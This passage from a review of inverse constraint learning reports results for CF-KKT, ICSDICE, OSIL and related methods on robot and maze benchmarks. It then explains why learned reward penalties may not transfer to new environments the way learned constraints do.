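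Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the second dataset each version allowed.

| Task | Truly allowed | KKT conditions only | Shortcuts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, moving fast | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| Ant, fast joints | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
| Hopper, bent foot joint | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, going far back | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
| Walker2d, moving fast | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

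With the KKT conditions alone, the learner trained only on safe behaviour and usually forbade too little. On four of the five tasks, it also ranked allowed states above forbidden ones about as well as chance, or worse. The full method forbade somewhat too much on every task, but still let some violations through because it put part of the boundary in the wrong place. Averaging over the 24 steps may add to the strictness, because training pushes c up along the whole of each kept copy, including steps that don't break the rule. On HalfCheetah, none of the kept copies broke the rule at the first step and 83 per cent did at the last.

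So CF-KKT requires positive evidence before it prohibits something, though that evidence is imagined. A simpler version of the method can easily revert to forbidding the unfamiliar. When Zhang and colleagues kept the shortcuts but replaced the KKT conditions with an instruction to allow what the expert did, the constraint allowed between 1 and 15 per cent of the second dataset. It had mostly learned to distinguish the expert's behaviour from everything else.

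They also tested the method in four two-dimensional mazes, where ICSDICE had 7,000 extra transitions that might include violations. Agents that planned with ICSDICE's map spent 14 to 21 per cent of their time inside the forbidden region. Agents spent 4 to 9 per cent there with CF-KKT's map, and up to 6 per cent with the true map because they sometimes clipped corners. ICSDICE's agents earned more reward in all four mazes, since going through the forbidden region is quicker. An imitation method with no explicit constraint almost never entered the forbidden region in one maze, but it reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points.

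The tests provide less evidence about learning from few demonstrations. A single expert run can be enough when the form of the rule is known and only one number is missing. A version of the method that solves the KKT conditions directly inferred −2.98 for HalfCheetah's limit of −3. On the Ant, where the demonstration was further from optimal, it inferred −2.05, which is too strict. The neural version had 50 expert runs per task, so its results don't show how well it would work with only a few.

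CF-KKT comes closest of the three to learning from safe records alone. Its constraint learner sees only expert data, but the robot's final policy also trains on the 200,000 transitions from other policies, after the constraint has filtered them. The method also assumes a known reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward with a network's approximation, violations rose from 15 to 89 on the second Ant task and from 54 to 134 on HalfCheetah. Training the network to match the slope of the true reward reduced violations to 67 and 51, but that requires knowing the slope.

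### Bad examples and corrected rewards

Some recent methods learn from examples of what not to do. Burnwal, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) present OSIL, an offline method that learns from trajectories somebody has marked as non-preferred. It estimates how likely a piece of behaviour is to belong to that group and uses the estimate as a cost. It needs no recorded rewards or labels for individual steps. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) similarly combines expert demonstrations with undesirable ones. These methods use direct evidence of harm instead of inferring harm from an action's absence from the data. To use them, a hospital would need records of bad outcomes, and somebody would have to identify those records.

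Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier methods perform poorly because of their nested training loops. Their simpler method did as well or better on a set of robot benchmarks, and they say it extends more easily to offline data. It treats the constraint as a correction to the reward, and that correction can fail when the task changes, as the learned penalties did in the CoCoRL tests.

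In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path to a goal earns 10 but passes through a forbidden state, and the next shortest earns 9 and avoids it. A learner that sees people take the second path could forbid the state or attach a penalty of, say, 1.5 to it. Either would explain the behaviour, since the penalty reduces the first path's value to 8.5. If the second path earns only 8 in a new environment, an agent that learned the prohibition still avoids the state, but one that learned the penalty passes through it. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude more generally that reward corrections such as this penalty are easier to learn but may not keep a policy safe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint itself largely avoids this problem.
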